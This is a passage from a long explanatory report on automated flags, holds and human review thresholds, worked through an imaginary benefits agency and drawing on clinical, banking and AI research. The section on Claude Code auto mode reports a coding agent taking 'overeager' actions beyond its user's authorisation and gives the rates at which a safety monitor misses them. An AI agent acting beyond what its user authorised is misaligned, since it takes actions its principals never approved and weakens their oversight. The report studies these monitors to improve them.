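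Doctors and patients were not assigned at random, so other changes between the two years, such as new guidance, different patients or new staff, could have contributed to the apparent effect of the alert. The researchers did not adjust for such differences. They did compare the same months in both years, which removes some seasonal variation. They also checked supportive treatment such as nasal sprays, which the alert did not mention. The share of patients given it rose only from 66% to 71%, a difference that could easily be chance. The alert also fired about as often in 2025 (3,037 times) as in 2024 (3,137 times). If patient numbers were similar, doctors' first choices had barely improved, and most of the change came after the alert interrupted them.

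The alert therefore probably worked, but the study cannot separate the effect of the interruption from that of the ready-made prescription that came with it. A doctor could comply with the sinusitis alert by accepting a better order, whereas complying with the Pennsylvania alerts meant giving up a drug. Even with the sinusitis alert, 70% of patients did not get the recommended treatment. The study also did not assess whether patients needed an antibiotic at all, and most people with acute sinusitis do not.

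A trial can keep changes over time from distorting the comparison by running the silent and visible versions of an alert at the same time. In *A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts*, software randomly assigned hospital patients with acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, to one of two groups. Clinicians saw a warning window about drugs the patient was taking if the patient was in the first group, while for the second group the system logged the alert without showing it to anyone.

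Non-randomised studies of alerts report benefits more often than randomised trials do. Bell, Khimji and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, reviewed 69 studies and found better prescribing in 50 of the 56 non-randomised studies (89%) and eight of the 13 randomised trials (62%). Both percentages could be too high, because researchers may be less likely to publish studies that find no effect.

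Only three of the 13 trials looked at what happened to patients. One found shorter stays in intensive care, another found a lower risk of injury, and the third was the Pennsylvania trial that the ethics board stopped. Of all 69 studies, 84% reported no patient outcomes. None of the 13 trials tested a passive alert, so the review has no randomised evidence on the kind of alert closest to a flag.

A trial of kidney injury alerts shows why the omission matters. *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports on 2,208 hospital patients with acute kidney injury in Nanjing, who were randomised into two groups. For half of them, the system sent the clinician a phone message with general advice, and nothing stopped if the clinician ignored it. The messages changed care substantially. For example, 83% of patients in the alert group received intravenous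 fluids, compared with 62% in the other group, and the share given anti-inflammatory painkillers, which can damage the kidneys, was 5% rather than 11%. But kidney function and survival were no better in the alert group.

*Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024) pooled 13 studies with 41,837 patients and also found no clear effect on deaths. With alerts, fewer patients progressed to more severe kidney injury, but the risk of dialysis was 16% higher. The evidence on dialysis is of very low certainty, and some of the additional dialysis may have been appropriate. An agency that judges its flags by how often staff act on them could have a similar problem, because more action on marked claims is a benefit only if the action is right.

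### Between a block and a flag

Organisations can combine features of the four responses. For example, they can block a case but offer a quick appeal, so reviewers only look at cases that someone disputes. This assumes that people with good grounds for appeal will come forward.

Suppose the imaginary agency blocks its 5,750 marked claims and reviews only those whose claimants appeal. If 80% of the valid claimants and half of the invalid ones appeal, reviewers have 4,360 cases to decide. If reviewers make errors at the same 10% rate as before, the result compares with an ordinary hold as follows.

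| | Hold every marked claim | Block, then review appeals |
|---|---|---|
| Claims reviewed | 5,750 | 4,360 |
| Invalid claims stopped | 720 | 760 |
| Valid claims stopped | 495 | 1,386 |

The appeal system requires 1,390 fewer reviews than a hold and stops 40 more invalid claims, but it leaves 891 more valid claimants unpaid. Most of the valid claims it stops belong to the 990 people who never appealed. Making appeals easier would reduce that number. But even if everyone with a valid claim appealed, they would do no better than under a hold, and they would have had to ask for a review.

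A soft stop that asks for a reason leaves the decision with the user. The review *Electronic Health Record Nudges and Health Care Quality and Outcomes* found that prompts requiring doctors to justify their choice were associated with more appropriate prescribing than prompts suggesting alternatives. This result is more encouraging than that of the Pennsylvania trial of a required response, perhaps because writing a justification takes more thought than answering an alert.

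Few people give a reason when it is optional. *Provider comments reveal barriers to EHR nudge effectiveness* (Viswanadham, Belli and colleagues, 2026) examines alerts that encouraged doctors at NYU Langone Health in New York to reduce diabetes drugs for older patients. Compliance with the guideline had risen by about five percentage points in a pilot at two clinics, but a randomised trial across the health system found no effect. Clinicians left comments on only 764 of 66,634 alerts. In 308 of those comments the clinician disagreed with the guideline, and 203 concerned poor fit with the clinician's work, such as an alert that had reached the wrong doctor. The comments were still useful, because the organisation can fix problems of fit without changing clinicians' minds about the guideline.

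Making the reason compulsory would produce more answers, but not necessarily honest ones. TechTarget describes a mandatory pain assessment that many clinicians completed in the fastest way, even when that made the record inaccurate. Staff in a benefits office would probably do the same if they were given a short list of reasons with a convenient first option.

A time limit on a hold prevents a case from waiting indefinitely. Since October 2024, British banks have been able to delay an outgoing payment by up to four business days if they have reasonable grounds to suspect that somebody other than the customer is committing fraud. The financial regulator's *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (FCA, 2024) says that an unusual payment is only a reason to start asking questions and is not necessarily suspicious. The bank must tell the customer about the delay and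 the reasons for it. It must also repay any interest or charges the delay causes, though not wider losses such as a missed investment, so the bank bears part of the cost of a false positive.

Banks can use the delay to talk a victim out of paying. Some firms the FCA consulted thought this could work better than an outright refusal, because a customer who trusts the fraudster might simply pay through another bank. They also asked what to do if four days pass and the bank still has only its original suspicion. The delay gives the bank time to investigate, but the FCA answered that it does not change the terms on which the bank may refuse the payment.

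The rules on suspected money laundering state more explicitly what happens when time runs out. A business can report a suspicious transaction and ask the National Crime Agency for a legal defence before going ahead. The Gambling Commission tells casinos that the business may proceed if the agency does not refuse within seven working days. An overworked agency therefore cannot stop a transaction merely by failing to answer. If the agency does refuse, a further 31-day stop begins, according to *Circular 008/2018* (2018).

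The imaginary agency could adopt the same default and pay any held claim that its reviewers have not reached by a deadline. If its reviewers could check only 4,600 claims a month, it would pay the other 1,150 without review, of which about 160 would be invalid and 990 valid. The agency would then bear the cost of having too few reviewers, which would give it a reason to hire more.

### A decision table for the agency

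The agency can treat some of the 5,750 marked claims differently from others. Suppose it sorts them by why they were marked and finds that precision varies widely. The figures below are invented, but they add up to the same 800 invalid and 4,950 valid claims.

| Reason for the mark | Marked claims | Precision | If the agency pays wrongly | If a valid claimant has to wait | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
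| The same payment has already gone out this month | 100 | 98% | It can recover the money slowly | Little harm, as the claimant has usually been paid | Block, with a telephone line for appeals |
| A first payment is going to a bank account that other claims use | 650 | 40% | The money may be gone within hours | Serious harm after a few days | Hold for two working days, then pay if nobody has decided |
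| Reported earnings do not fit the award | 4,000 | 11% | It loses another month's overpayment, much of it recoverable | Rent or food money is missing | Flag, and write to the claimant while paying |
| A new rule that nobody has tested has picked out the claim | 1,000 | 2%, which the agency does not yet know | Unknown | Rent or food money is missing | Log, and check a sample later |

Claims that share a bank account show why the agency cannot choose an action on precision alone. More than half of these claims are valid, perhaps because relatives share an account, but holding them is reasonable because a fraudulent payment would be hard to recover and a reviewer can telephone the claimant the same day. The agency needs to do about 30 of these reviews each working day. If it could not staff them, many held claims would be paid when the two-day limit expired, and the agency would have to decide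 whether 40% precision justified blocking them instead.

Following the table leaves 392 valid claimants waiting for money, compared with 4,950 if the agency holds everything, but more invalid claims get paid. With their usual 10% error rate, reviewers would release 26 invalid claims from the hold. The agency would also pay the 422 invalid claims it only flagged and the 20 it only logged, for a total of 468, compared with 80 if it held everything. For each additional invalid claim it pays that month, almost twelve valid claimants get their money on time. Reviewers would find about 380 of the flagged invalid claims during the month, so most of those would cost the agency one payment each.

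The reviewers would also misjudge about 358 valid claims in the flagged group. The agency would at least have sent those claimants a letter, and given them a chance to answer it, before it stopped anything.

The new rule will stay in the last row until somebody checks the claims it has marked. A random sample of 200 logged claims would contain about four invalid ones. That is too few to measure the rule's precision exactly, but enough to show that the precision is well below the flagged group's 11% and that sending all 1,000 claims to reviewers would be a poor use of their time.

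## Setting the thresholds for automatic decision and human review

The agency in the decision table blocks claims that are 98% likely to be invalid and only logs those that are 2% likely to be. A review becomes worth its cost at some probability between these two, and stops being worth it at a higher one, where the claim is almost certainly invalid. The agency can calculate both thresholds if it puts a price on each kind of mistake.

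### Three bands from three costs

Let *p* be the probability that a claim is invalid. Paying an invalid claim (a miss) costs *M*, stopping a valid one costs *F*, and a review costs *r*. Reviewers mistakenly release a share *m* of the invalid claims they see and stop a share *f* of the valid ones. These values determine the expected cost of paying a claim, stopping it or sending it to review.

| Response | Expected cost |
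|---|---|
| Allow | *pM* |
| Block | (1 − *p*)*F* |
| Review | *r* + *pmM* + (1 − *p*)*fF* |

Every review costs the agency the reviewer's pay, and the agency also bears the cost when the reviewer releases an invalid claim or stops a valid one.

Without reviewers, the agency should block a claim when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, which happens when *p* is above *F*/(*M* + *F*). With reviewers, there are two comparisons to make. Reviewing costs less than allowing if *r* + *pmM* + (1 − *p*)*fF* is less than *pM*, and solving for *p* gives the lower threshold:

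*p* > (*r* + *fF*) / ((1 − *m*)*M* + *fF*).

Reviewing costs less than blocking if the same sum is less than (1 − *p*)*F*, which gives the upper threshold:

*p* < ((1 − *f*)*F* − *r*) / ((1 − *f*)*F* + *mM*).

Suppose now that paying an invalid claim costs the imaginary agency £1,000, blocking a valid one costs £500 and a review costs £20. Without reviewers, the agency should block any claim that is more than one-third likely to be invalid. If it has reviewers who misjudge 10% of valid claims and 10% of invalid ones, it should pay claims whose probability of being invalid is below 70/950, or about 0.07, block those above 430/550, or about 0.78, and review the rest.

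These thresholds match the decision table. The duplicate payments (98%) are in the top band, the shared bank accounts (40%) and mismatched earnings (11%) are in the middle, and the untested rule's claims (2%) are at the bottom. Reviewing all 5,750 marked claims would cost the agency £442,500 a month in reviews and mistakes. Using the three bands would cost about £381,000, and most of the saving comes from not reviewing the claims that the untested rule marked.

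The formulas do not determine whether a review should be a hold or a flag. A hold also makes every valid claimant wait. If the wait does £30 of harm to each of them, the lower threshold rises to about 0.10, and holding the claims with mismatched earnings would save only about £3 per claim. This supports flagging those claims instead.

The thresholds apply to individual claims, so an agency with a calibrated score for each claim should compare that score, rather than the queue's average, with the thresholds. The 5,750 marked claims have an average 14% chance of being invalid, which is well inside the review band, but a fifth of them are not worth reviewing.

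Different claim amounts may also need different thresholds. If a miss costs £5,000 and the other costs stay the same, the review band runs from about 0.02 to 0.45. The band changes much less if wrongly stopping a large claim also does more harm than wrongly stopping a small one, as it usually does in benefits.

### The reject option and the cost of an imperfect reviewer

In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, Chow (1970) derived the best rule for a pattern recognition system that may reject a case instead of classifying it. According to *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, the rule is to reject a case when the expected loss from classifying it is greater than a fixed penalty for rejecting it.

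A fixed cost would mean that the agency's reviewers never make mistakes. The thresholds would then be *r*/*M* and 1 − *r*/*F*, and the agency would review everything between 0.02 and 0.96.

In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer dropped the assumption of a perfect second opinion. Under their approach, a doctor should neither test nor treat if disease is improbable enough, treat without testing if it is probable enough, and order a test in between. Like a reviewer, the test has a cost and can be wrong. The formulas in *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* are the same as the agency's, with the test's error rates in place of *m* and *f*. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* describes the test as splitting a single treatment threshold in two, much as the agency's reviewers split its threshold of one-third into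 0.07 and 0.78.

How far apart the two thresholds are depends heavily on how good the reviewers are.

| Reviewer | *m* | *f* | Review costs least when *p* is between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never wrong | 0 | 0 | 0.02 and 0.96 |
| Wrong on a tenth of each kind of claim | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.07 and 0.78 |
| Stops half of the valid claims | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.23 and 0.66 |
| Confirms nine marks in ten, valid or not | 0.1 | 0.9 | No value |

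In the last row, the formulas put the lower threshold at 0.35 and the upper one at 0.20, so there is no review band. This reviewer stops 90% of both invalid and valid claims, so the reviewer's decision gives no information about whether a claim is valid. The agency would do better to decide by the score alone, even if review were free.

A review is worth most at *p* = *F*/(*M* + *F*), where allowing and blocking cost the same. For the agency, they each cost £333 at that point, and a review costs £20 plus (*m* + *f*) × £333, so no claim is worth reviewing unless *m* + *f* is below 0.94. A reviewer who confirmed nine in ten marks on valid claims but never released an invalid one would fall just below that limit, and would save at most £13 a claim.

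If the agency has too few reviewers for the whole band, it should therefore keep the claims closest to one-third. (Murić and Minton (2026), in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, put the centre at 0.5, because they count both kinds of error equally and assume a perfect reviewer.)

The formulas imply that an agency with poor reviewers should send them fewer claims and block more automatically. The agency could instead improve its reviews. At *p* = 0.4, reducing *f* from 0.5 to 0.1 lowers the cost of a review from £210 to £90. On the 650 claims with shared bank accounts, that would save £78,000 a month, which would pay for a good deal of training.

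### Learning which cases to defer

So far *m* and *f* have been the same for every claim, but a reviewer may be excellent with wage slips and poor with self-employed accounts. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, called the problem of accounting for these differences "learning to defer". They proved that the reject option is learning to defer with a reviewer whose expected loss is the same on every case.

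One of their examples is a model that detects skin cancer but is unreliable on melanomas without pigment. Under the reject option, it would pass these cases to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the model should make the decision despite its uncertainty. Their simplest method fits two thresholds to an existing model's scores, choosing them to suit the combined output of the model and the person.

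Mozannar and Sontag (2020) stated in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* that, when all errors are equally serious and the expert's time is free, the best rule is to defer if the expert is at least as likely to be right as the model's best guess. To train a model to follow this rule, they gave it one output for each possible answer and one for deferring. They rewarded the correct answer on every example, and also rewarded deferring on examples the expert got right. They proved that the ideal solution to this training problem is the best rule.

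Training the model together with the deferral rule can also change what the model learns. Suppose an expert is perfect on the larger of two groups of cases, and the model is too simple to fit both groups. If the model is trained alone, it would do badly on both. If it is trained with the deferral rule, it can specialise in the smaller group and leave the larger one to the expert. The system would then perform better overall, even though the model would perform worse by itself.

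The evidence for these methods comes largely from simulated experts. Madras and colleagues used partly synthetic data because real decisions were hard to obtain. Mozannar and Sontag used synthetic experts in their chest X-ray experiments, though some of their image experiments used human labels. To apply the methods, an agency needs examples for which it knows both the reviewer's decision and the right answer. Few agencies have many of these, because reviewers see only marked claims and their decision is often the only answer on record.

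Later researchers extended the methods to several experts, so that the system chooses whom to ask as well as whether to ask. They also strengthened the mathematical guarantees. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) points out that several earlier training methods lacked a seemingly basic guarantee that training will find a combination that makes no mistakes if the family of models under consideration contains one.

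Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026) proved in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* that the part of the system that assigns cases must be able to identify where the person is better than the model. In general, it cannot do this perfectly if the person uses information that the system does not have. Suppose that a model is 80% accurate on a set of claims that it cannot tell apart. The reviewer is right 95% of the time when the claimant answers the telephone, which happens for half of the claims, and 55% of the time otherwise. The reviewer's average is 75%, so the system decides every claim itself and is right 80% of the time. With information about which claimants would answer, it could have sent those claims to the reviewer and raised overall accuracy to 87.5%.

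This is awkward because additional information is the best reason to have a reviewer. If a system could predict every decision a reviewer would make, the agency could use its predictions instead.

A reviewer's error rates can also change with the mix of cases. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) asked 226 people to classify 150 galaxy images, which a deferral system had passed on, as smooth or not smooth. For some participants 10% of the images were smooth, for others 50%, and for others 90%. Participants correctly classified 79% of the smooth images when 10% of images were smooth, 72% when half were, and 62% when 90% were. Accuracy on the other galaxies also fell as they became more common.

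The researchers suspect that participants expected a more even mix and began to doubt themselves after giving the same answer many times in a row. That explanation is tentative, because it comes from an exploratory analysis and the participants were not experts and received no feedback. If caseworkers behave the same way, though, a queue in which six out of seven claims are valid would raise *f*, the share of valid claims that they stop. Values of *m* and *f* measured on an evenly mixed set of test cases may therefore not apply to the real queue.

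Deferral systems tend to defer some kinds of cases more often than others. In another part of the study, Pesenti and colleagues trained three such systems on chest X-rays. About 3% of the X-rays in the training data belonged to the rarer class. When set to defer 10% of all cases, the systems deferred between 38% and 48% of the rarer ones.

### When the probabilities are wrong

The three-band rule also depends on *p* being accurate. If a model gives a claim a score of 0.80 when only 60% of such claims are invalid, the agency would block it at an expected cost of £200, although a review would have cost £100. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the probabilities contain errors, and that setting a separate threshold for each class can give better results. The agency can correct the errors more directly by grouping past cases by score, finding the share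 of each group that turned out to be invalid, and using that share as *p*.

If the agency uses its reviewers' decisions to do this, the reviewers' mistakes will inflate the result, as they inflated the tool's overall precision from 14% to 21%. For the untested rule, whose true precision is 2%, reviewers with a 10% error rate would stop 1.8% of the claims correctly and 9.8% wrongly. The apparent precision would be 11.6%, and the agency would conclude that the claims were worth reviewing. With that error rate, every group of claims would seem at least 10% invalid, so none would fall below the lower threshold of 0.07, and the agency would never find a reason to stop reviewing any group.

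If the agency knows its reviewers' error rates, it can correct for them. When reviewers stop a share *q* of a group, the true share of invalid claims is (*q* − *f*)/(1 − *m* − *f*). For the untested rule this is (0.116 − 0.1)/0.8, or 2%. The correction is sensitive to *f*. If the agency believed *f* was 8% when it was really 10%, it would calculate 4.4%, more than twice the true share. For a rule with low precision, it is safer to have experienced staff check a small sample thoroughly.

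### An experiment that measured where people help

The agency could measure how often its reviewers are right at each level of *p* instead of estimating *m* and *f* separately. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky did this for fact-checking in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025, revised January 2026), then tested whether the resulting thresholds worked.

Participants judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. About 65% of the statements were true. OpenAI's GPT-4o, without internet access, first estimated the probability that each statement was true, and the researchers recalibrated its estimates. Participants could search the web and earned more for accurate answers.

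The researchers define *V*(*x*) as the probability that a person classifies a statement correctly after seeing an AI assessment of *x*. An AI that decides alone is right with probability *x* if it answers "true" and 1 − *x* if it answers "false", so people should decide only where *V*(*x*) is higher than both. This is the three-band rule when both kinds of error are equally bad and review is free.

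In the first stage, 1,501 participants each judged 30 statements and always saw the AI assessment. They were right 73.5% of the time, almost the same as GPT-4o alone (73.3%). When the assessment was 0.5, no better than a coin toss, participants were right 62% of the time. But when it was below 0.33 or above 0.69, they would have done better to copy it. The best policy was therefore to automate the decisions on those statements and have people judge the rest.

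Participants did badly on the statements where the AI was confident mainly because they trusted their own judgement too much. Of the statements they rated as certainly false, 29% were true. The researchers estimate that correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting their underuse of the AI assessment would have added only 0.1. Participants also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when the assessment was 0.5, but this did little harm. The main problem was that people departed from the AI's answer too often, which is the opposite of automation bias. Professionals may differ. An earlier study of radiologists, which Agarwal also worked on, found that they gave too little weight to the AI but were not overconfident.

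Nobody could test every possible way of dividing the work and presenting the AI's assessments, so the researchers assumed that accuracy depends only on the probability people see, not on how the AI arrived at it or how it is worded on screen. On that assumption, *V* predicts the accuracy of any policy. The second stage tested these predictions with 2,000 new participants, who each judged eight statements under each of five policies.

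| Who decides | What people see | Predicted accuracy | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI below 0.33 and above 0.69; people in between | The AI assessment | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| AI below 0.39 and above 0.68; people in between | The average for the statements they receive | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| People | The AI assessment | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People | One of three levels: low, middle or high | 73.2% | 72.5% |
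| People | The share of all statements that are true | 67.3% | 68.9% |

All five predictions were within 1.6 points of the result. The largest error was for people who had no help from the AI. They did better than predicted, probably because the statements GPT-4o was confident about were also slightly easier for people, which the assumption doesn't account for.

Automating the cases where the AI was confident and showing people its assessment of the rest was 2.6 percentage points more accurate than having people decide every case with the same help, and 1.6 points more accurate than GPT-4o alone. It also cut the average time people spent per statement from about 45 seconds to 20. The accuracy gains are modest, but there was little room for larger ones. A statistical model that combined each participant's stated probability with the AI assessment in the best way the researchers could find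 reached only 75.3% accuracy.

Once the confident cases were automated, showing people the AI assessment made almost no difference to accuracy (74.9% against 74.7%, which could easily be chance). *V* is nearly flat between the two thresholds, so an assessment of 0.4 helped people about as much as one of 0.6. When people decided every case, however, seeing the assessment improved their accuracy by more than three points. DWP hides the fraud score from the employees who review its Universal Credit advances. The experiment suggests that hiding a score reduces accuracy only slightly if reviewers receive only doubtful cases, but more if they also receive cases that could have been automated.

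The exact thresholds will not transfer to a benefits agency, because the participants were members of the public judging neutral facts in under a minute and the calculation treats their time as free. People helped most at an assessment of 0.5, where they were right 12 percentage points more often than the AI. If checking a statement cost more than about 12% of what an error costs, asking a person would never be worthwhile.

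### What a stronger model would change

GPT-4o was right only about 73% of the time, and current models are much better. A stronger model would not necessarily change the thresholds, because they depend on how serious errors are and how well people judge cases at each probability. But more of its assessments would fall near 0 and 1 and fewer in the middle, as Agarwal and colleagues note.

The effect on reviewers' workload could be large. If a calibrated model is right 95% of the time, at most about 16% of statements can be in the band from 0.33 to 0.69. The model is at most 69% confident there, so a larger share would bring its average accuracy below 95%. If all its doubtful statements were scored at exactly 0.5, they would make up 10% of the total. Reviewers who judged 62% of those correctly would raise the system's overall accuracy by only 1.2 points.

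Even that may overestimate the reviewers, because the statements on which a stronger model is still uncertain are likely to be harder for people too. If people were right only 52% of the time at an assessment of 0.5, *m* and *f* would rise in the agency's formulas and the band would shrink almost to nothing. But a reviewer with information that the model lacks, such as a bank statement or a telephone call, could remain useful however well the model read the claim form. An agency that upgrades its model should therefore measure its reviewers again on the cases where the new model is uncertain.

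### A second check before the reviewer

An organisation can also automate the second review, running a quick check on every case and a slower, more careful one only on the cases that the first check marks. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, built such a system for Claude Code, a programming agent that runs commands on the user's computer. By default, the agent asks its user to approve each command. Users approve 93% of them, so many probably do not read each request closely. In "auto mode", a model decides instead.

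Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) describes a system that lets routine actions, such as reading a file, go ahead without a check. For other actions, a model first decides whether to block without reasoning, under instructions to err on the side of blocking. If it decides to block, the same model examines the same information again and reasons before it answers. Anthropic tested the system on ordinary actions from its employees' work, on "overeager" actions in which the agent had gone beyond what its user authorised, and on artificial examples of data leaks.

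| | Ordinary actions wrongly blocked (10,000) | Overeager actions missed (52) | Artificial data leaks missed (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both checks | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The changes had to go in these directions because the second check can only release actions that the first one marked. It released about 95% of the harmless actions in that group and about 11% of the overeager ones. It could not catch overeager actions that the first check had let through, which is why Anthropic made the first check so cautious. The 17% is a rough figure because it is based on only 52 actions, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

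Whether the second check is worthwhile depends on how common dangerous actions are and how much harm each kind of error does. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, then in 10,000 actions the second check would prevent about 810 wrongful blocks and let through one more dangerous action. It would be worthwhile unless a miss does more than about 780 times as much harm as a wrongful block. Deleting a company's live database could easily do that much harm, because a wrongful block in auto mode does very little. The agent is told why its action was blocked and usually finds another way to do the task.

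Wrongful blocks do more harm as they accumulate, because the system stops the agent and calls in the user after 20 blocks in a session or three in a row. An agent doing nothing wrong would reach 20 blocks after about 235 actions on average with the first check alone, and after about 5,000 with both. The second check therefore makes long unattended tasks possible. Anthropic recommends auto mode mainly to people who would otherwise run the agent with no checks, and says it does not replace careful human review where the stakes are high.

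In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had identified the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. Anthropic tried rewriting the instructions and found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. A second check that uses different information, as HMRC's check of employment records did, is more likely to catch this kind of mistake.

Suppose the imaginary agency found a second check as accurate as Anthropic's and ran it on the 5,750 marked claims. The check would release about 4,700 valid claims and, wrongly, 89 invalid ones. About 940 claims would remain marked, and precision would rise from 14% to 75%. The total cost of reviews and mistakes would fall from £442,500 to about £191,000, plus the cost of running the second check.

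Human review would then save much less. Before the second check, reviewing a marked claim saved an average of £62 compared with paying it. Afterwards, the average claim in the queue is just below the upper threshold of 0.78, and reviewing it saves only £16 compared with blocking it. Even that saving assumes that reviewers still get only 10% of claims wrong. The agency measured that rate on a queue of mostly valid claims, whereas three-quarters of the claims in the new queue are invalid.

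## Staffing and ordering the review queue

Without a second automated check, the imaginary agency needs people to review all 5,750 marked claims. At 15 minutes each, the reviews take about 1,440 hours a month. A full-time reviewer might have 120 usable hours a month after leave, training and meetings, so the agency needs 12 reviewers.

Twelve reviewers can complete 5,760 reviews a month, only ten more than the agency needs. If one of them is ill for a week, the team completes about 110 fewer reviews and then takes 11 months to catch up. Claims also arrive unevenly, and reviewers who run out of work on a quiet day cannot use that time to review claims that arrive later.

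### When reviewers fall behind

Suppose vacancies cut the team's capacity to 5,000 reviews a month, which takes the loss of fewer than two people. The backlog then grows by 750 claims a month and reaches 4,500 after six months. If reviewers take the oldest claim first, a new claim then waits about 27 days (4,500/5,000 of a 30-day month). If the agency then hired just enough people to keep up with new claims, the wait would stop growing but would not get shorter.

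One remedy is to raise the threshold for review. Under its decision table, the agency blocks the 100 duplicate payments and only logs the 1,000 claims from the untested rule. That leaves 4,650 claims a month to review, 350 fewer than the team can handle. Applying the table to the backlog as well would remove about 860 waiting claims at once, and the team could clear the rest in ten or eleven months.

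The agency could instead hire two more reviewers. Its thresholds are based on costs of £1,000 for paying an invalid claim, £500 for stopping a valid one and £20 for a review. At those costs, reviewing an average marked claim saves £62 compared with paying it without review, so the 750 extra reviews would save about £47,000 a month. They would save less if the agency had already stopped reviewing the claims where review saves the least.

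Shortening each review from 15 minutes to 13 would also close the gap, and would save the agency about £15,000 a month in reviewers' time. But if the shorter reviews raised both of the reviewers' error rates from 10% to 10.5%, the additional mistakes would cost about £16,000. An agency that shortens reviews should check that accuracy has not fallen, but a change of half a percentage point is very hard to detect.

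### When time runs out

The last option is to let some claims expire without review. If 750 typical marked claims expire each month, about 104 are invalid and 646 are valid. The default on expiry determines whether the harm comes from approving the invalid claims or rejecting the valid ones.

| If nobody decides in time | What happens to the person waiting | What happens to the agency |
|---|---|---|
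| Pay the claim | Gets the money, but only after the full wait | Pays 104 invalid claims |
| Refuse it | Loses the payment and must appeal, although nobody has looked at the claim | Stops 646 valid claims |
| Keep holding it | Has neither the money nor a decision to appeal against | Adds 750 claims to the backlog |
| Pass it to a senior reviewer | Waits longer but gets a decision | Needs about 190 hours of senior staff time |

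Paying the expired claims would cost about £104,000 and refusing them about £323,000. Refusal would be cheaper only for claims above the one-third threshold, such as those with shared bank accounts, and those claimants would then bear the consequences of the agency's staff shortage.

Refusing a command from an AI agent is usually the safer default. The task stops until the user returns, but the user can approve the command then.

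If the team is always behind and takes the oldest claim first, a time limit still leaves long waits, because the backlog grows until the oldest claims start to expire. With a 14-day limit, nearly every claim then waits about 14 days, including those that reviewers reach. The agency could do the same 5,000 reviews with hardly any delay by choosing 750 claims as they arrive and paying them immediately, without review. It could choose the claims where a review is worth least, instead of leaving the choice to chance.

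### Approvals that go out of date

The facts of a claim can change during a long wait for review. If the tool marked a claim on the 1st and a reviewer opens it on the 28th, the claimant may have reported a new job in between, so the agency should recalculate the score before the review. Facts can also change between approval and payment. If a reviewer approves an award of £600 and the program then recalculates it as £900, the agency has no valid approval for the £900 payment.

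An AI agent might propose a change to a company's software that a person reviews in one system, while the agent holds the credential to make the change in another. A log of the approval does not establish which version the person saw, and nothing forces the agent to wait for the approval. *Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) presents a safeguard against both problems.

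In the proposed design, the approval record contains a digital fingerprint of the version approved, the evidence the reviewer saw and the version of the rules in force. A separate program holds the only credential for the action. Just before acting, it compares the record with the pending action and, if they don't match, blocks the action and sends it back.

This would catch the change from £600 to £900, but not necessarily a new job that the claimant reported after the review, because the job is not in the recorded evidence. To catch the new job, the agency would have to fetch the earnings record again before paying and compare it with the one the reviewer saw.

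The design also allows an old approval to replace a new review if the rules are the same, the relevant evidence matches and the original reviewer is still authorised. Bindschaedler and colleagues tested this by replaying 271,035 recorded decisions from public datasets, without deploying the system or having data on reviewers' authority. Reusing decisions would have avoided 0.9% of code reviews, 17% of translation reviews and 72% of reviews of writing suggestions. But in about 38% of the avoided writing reviews, the person's actual decision differed from the reused one. For writing reviews, the test compared the preceding text and the type of prompt but not the suggestion itself. A benefits agency would make the same mistake if it approved this month's claim because the claimant's details matched last month's, without comparing the amounts.

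### Which claim to open first

The order of the queue affects how long each person waits and, when the team can't review everything, which claims get reviewed.

| Order | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | Simple, and easy to explain to claimants | An urgent claim waits behind trivial ones |
| Highest score | Finds the most invalid claims | Claims with low scores may never reach a reviewer |
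| Highest expected harm | Puts reviewers where delay does most damage | Somebody has to estimate the harm |
| Nearest deadline | Few claims expire if the team has enough capacity | When the team is overloaded, it keeps working on claims that are about to expire |

If the agency can review 5,000 claims, it would catch about 696 of the 800 invalid ones by taking claims in order of arrival, and about 785 by taking the highest scores first. But if it takes the highest scores first, reviewers never reach 750 of the claims marked by the untested rule, about 735 of which are valid. This does little harm if the agency pays those claims while they wait, but if it holds them, the people most likely to be honest wait longest.

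Ranking claims by expected harm therefore gives opposite review orders for holds and flags. While the agency holds a claim, delay harms the claimant if the claim is valid. The expected harm of each day's wait is the probability that the claim is valid multiplied by how much a day without the money would harm that person. Other things being equal, reviewers should start with the lowest scores. When the agency flags a claim but keeps paying it, delay costs money if the claim is invalid, so reviewers should start with the highest scores.

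The order should also depend on how long each review takes. Suppose one claim costs £10 for each day it waits and takes an hour to review, while another costs £5 a day and takes 15 minutes. The reviewer should do the second claim first, because it delays the first by only 15 minutes. Queueing theorists call this the *cμ* rule. The reviewer divides each claim's daily cost of waiting by its review time and starts with the highest result.

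Taking the nearest deadline first differs from taking the oldest claim first only when claims have different time limits, as the agency's do. It holds claims with shared bank accounts for two working days, but it can review mismatched earnings at any time before the next payment. It could start each day with the 30 or so held claims, which take seven or eight hours in total, and spend the remaining time on flagged claims, largest expected overpayment first. To stop any flagged claim from waiting indefinitely, it could move those that have missed one payment date to the front.

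### Matching claims to reviewers

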